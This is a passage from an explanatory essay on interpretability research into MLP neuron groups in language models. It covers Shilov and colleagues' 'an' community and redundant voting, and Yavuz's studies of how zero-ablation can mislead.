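The KL divergence is zero when an intervention doesn't change the model's output probabilities. Suppose a model gives one token 90% and another 10%. The divergence is 0.37 if an intervention changes these to 50% each, and 3.82 if it changes them to 1% and 99%.

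For a prompt and a set of layers, a community has to pass three tests:

1. Setting its neurons to zero gives a divergence of at least 0.7, so they are necessary.
2. Setting all the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero, apart from the always-on ones, gives a divergence of at most 0.2, so the community is sufficient.
3. Setting the community and the others to zero together gives at least 0.7. Otherwise, the second test would be too easy, because the layers would hardly matter.

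Their main example is a group of six neurons, in six layers between layer 2 and layer 14, that promotes words starting with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, and words the model had expected became about 150 times less likely on geometric average. For example, the top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Keeping only the group of six and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in the six layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053, so expected words became about 5% less likely.

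Removing the six neurons did more harm than removing nearly everything in their layers, which gave a median of 3.15. This may be because some of the other neurons promote words that would be correct after "a", and the six normally outweigh them.

### Redundant voting

Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts. They kept the other neurons in these layers at zero, except for the always-on ones.

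| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one neuron has almost no effect, even if it is the one in layer 14, which is by far the most useful on its own. The researchers call this redundant voting. The neurons contribute unequally to the same outcome, and several different combinations are enough to produce it.

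This pattern can arise even if each neuron always makes the same contribution, without detecting the loss of others and making up for it. Suppose the odds of a vowel word are 1 to 20 without the group, and each neuron multiplies them by 10. With all six neurons, the odds are 50,000 to 1, and with five they are 5,000 to 1, so the prediction barely changes. With one neuron, they are 1 to 2. A neuron's effect on the prediction becomes visible only when few others are left.

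By contrast, in a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. We therefore can't infer much about any one neuron from the fact that its group is necessary.

### One prompt in ten

Communities passed all three tests on 10.3% of the new prompts. Of the communities that the researchers classified, nearly half complete common phrases such as "each other". Only 2.9% handle grammar, but these cover 15.3% of the prompts that the classified communities explain, because grammatical agreement comes up so often.

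To see how much of this coverage could be luck, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities while keeping each neuron in its layer. In a smaller run with one million prompts, the real communities covered 9.9% of prompts, more than three times the roughly 3% covered by the shuffled ones. Even 3% is high for meaningless groups, because each prompt has many chances to be covered. Any of thousands of communities can cover it, and each can do so in any subset of its layers.

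A prompt counts as explained even if a community accounts for only one layer's contribution to the prediction. Requiring at least four layers lowers the coverage to 8.7%, and requiring twelve lowers it to 3.3%. The rest of the model works normally during the tests, so even a community that accounts for twelve layers is well short of a full explanation. But the search probably missed many groups, because it looked only at the last token and put each neuron in one community at a time.

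### Twelve neurons that carried no answer

Every test of these communities sets neurons to zero. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how this can mislead. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities with two possible answers, A and B, and chose the 12 MLP neurons whose removal most affected the result. Setting them to zero reduced the margin between the right and wrong letters by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. Zeroing the chosen neurons also reduced the margin on rephrased questions and on ten new ones.

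By the usual standards, this looks like a group of neurons that helps the model recall capitals. Yavuz then gave the neurons their activations from other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed, even when the other question had a different correct letter. This happened because the activations were nearly the same for every question. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average by only 0.12.

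If a neuron adds $w a$ to the margin, where $a$ is its activation and $w$ a fixed weight, the two interventions change the margin by

$$\text{zero: } -wa \qquad\qquad \text{value } a' \text{ from another prompt: } w(a' - a)$$

With $a = 2.53$ and a difference of 0.12, zeroing has about 20 times as large an effect. It removes a constant that the later layers rely on, as well as any information about the question. The original result was right that these neurons affect the answer, but the experiment provides no evidence that they carry information about Paris or Stockholm.

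### Different neurons, same answer

In a second study, Yavuz looked at how much of a group is needed, following up an example in Cammarata's essay. In that example, removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B made it answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with Simba instead of Scar. Yavuz used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. He set 12 neurons to the activations they had when the model was asked only the first step ("Who is the main character?"). The model then began its answer with that step's result in 26 of 32 cases, but never when he used random neurons instead.

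He tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Between one and eight neurons were enough to switch the model to the other answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group could do this, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do it alone. So even when a group of 12 neurons changed the answer, other neurons could have done the same.

Disjoint groups of neurons can each reverse an answer even if every neuron makes its own separate contribution. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 and removing any one of four neurons shifts the margin by 2. Removing any two reverses the answer, so two disjoint pairs would each work. If the lead were 7, all four would be needed, and the group would look unique. Yavuz's results fit this account. The effects of the neurons roughly added up, and disjoint subsets worked in 13 of 15 cases where the lead was below 4 but only 4 of 13 where it was larger. He chose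 the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact split is less reliable than the general pattern.

### Choosing what to put in a neuron's place

Both communities have relied heavily on removing neurons by setting their activations to zero. Examples include the work on erasing neurons in translation models and on removing knowledge neurons from BERT. Zeroing seemed safer for MLP neurons because many are close to zero when they are off, but the 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B show that some are never off. Language researchers had a better method by 2021, when Finlayson and colleagues replaced activations with values from a matching sentence. A year later, Mueller and colleagues explained that zero is a poor replacement because a neuron may never be zero on real text.

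The problem affects some earlier results more than others. Lakretz and colleagues found that removing unit 776 harmed only sentences with plural subjects. This alone does not show that the unit carries number, because removing a unit that always favoured plural verbs, whatever the subject, would have the same effect. Their recordings rule out that explanation by showing that the unit's activity depends on the subject's number and keeps that information past the second noun. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their experiment with averages and again found larger losses than for random dimensions. Arora and colleagues used averages from the start, then switched to zero and found that neurons still gave the smallest circuits.

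The question is still open for the communities in Llama. Excluding the always-on neurons removes the most obvious constants, but a neuron could be constant across one kind of prompt and inactive elsewhere. Zeroing could also make the method miss communities, because the sufficiency test removes every constant that the other neurons supply.

The replacement values also have to suit the claim being tested. Giving the six "an" neurons their values from other prompts ending in "an" would probably change little, but this wouldn't be evidence against the claim, since the neurons should have similar values on all such prompts. A better test would use their values from the same prompts with "a" in place of "an". If the neurons do what Shilov and colleagues think, the model should start to favour words that begin with a consonant.
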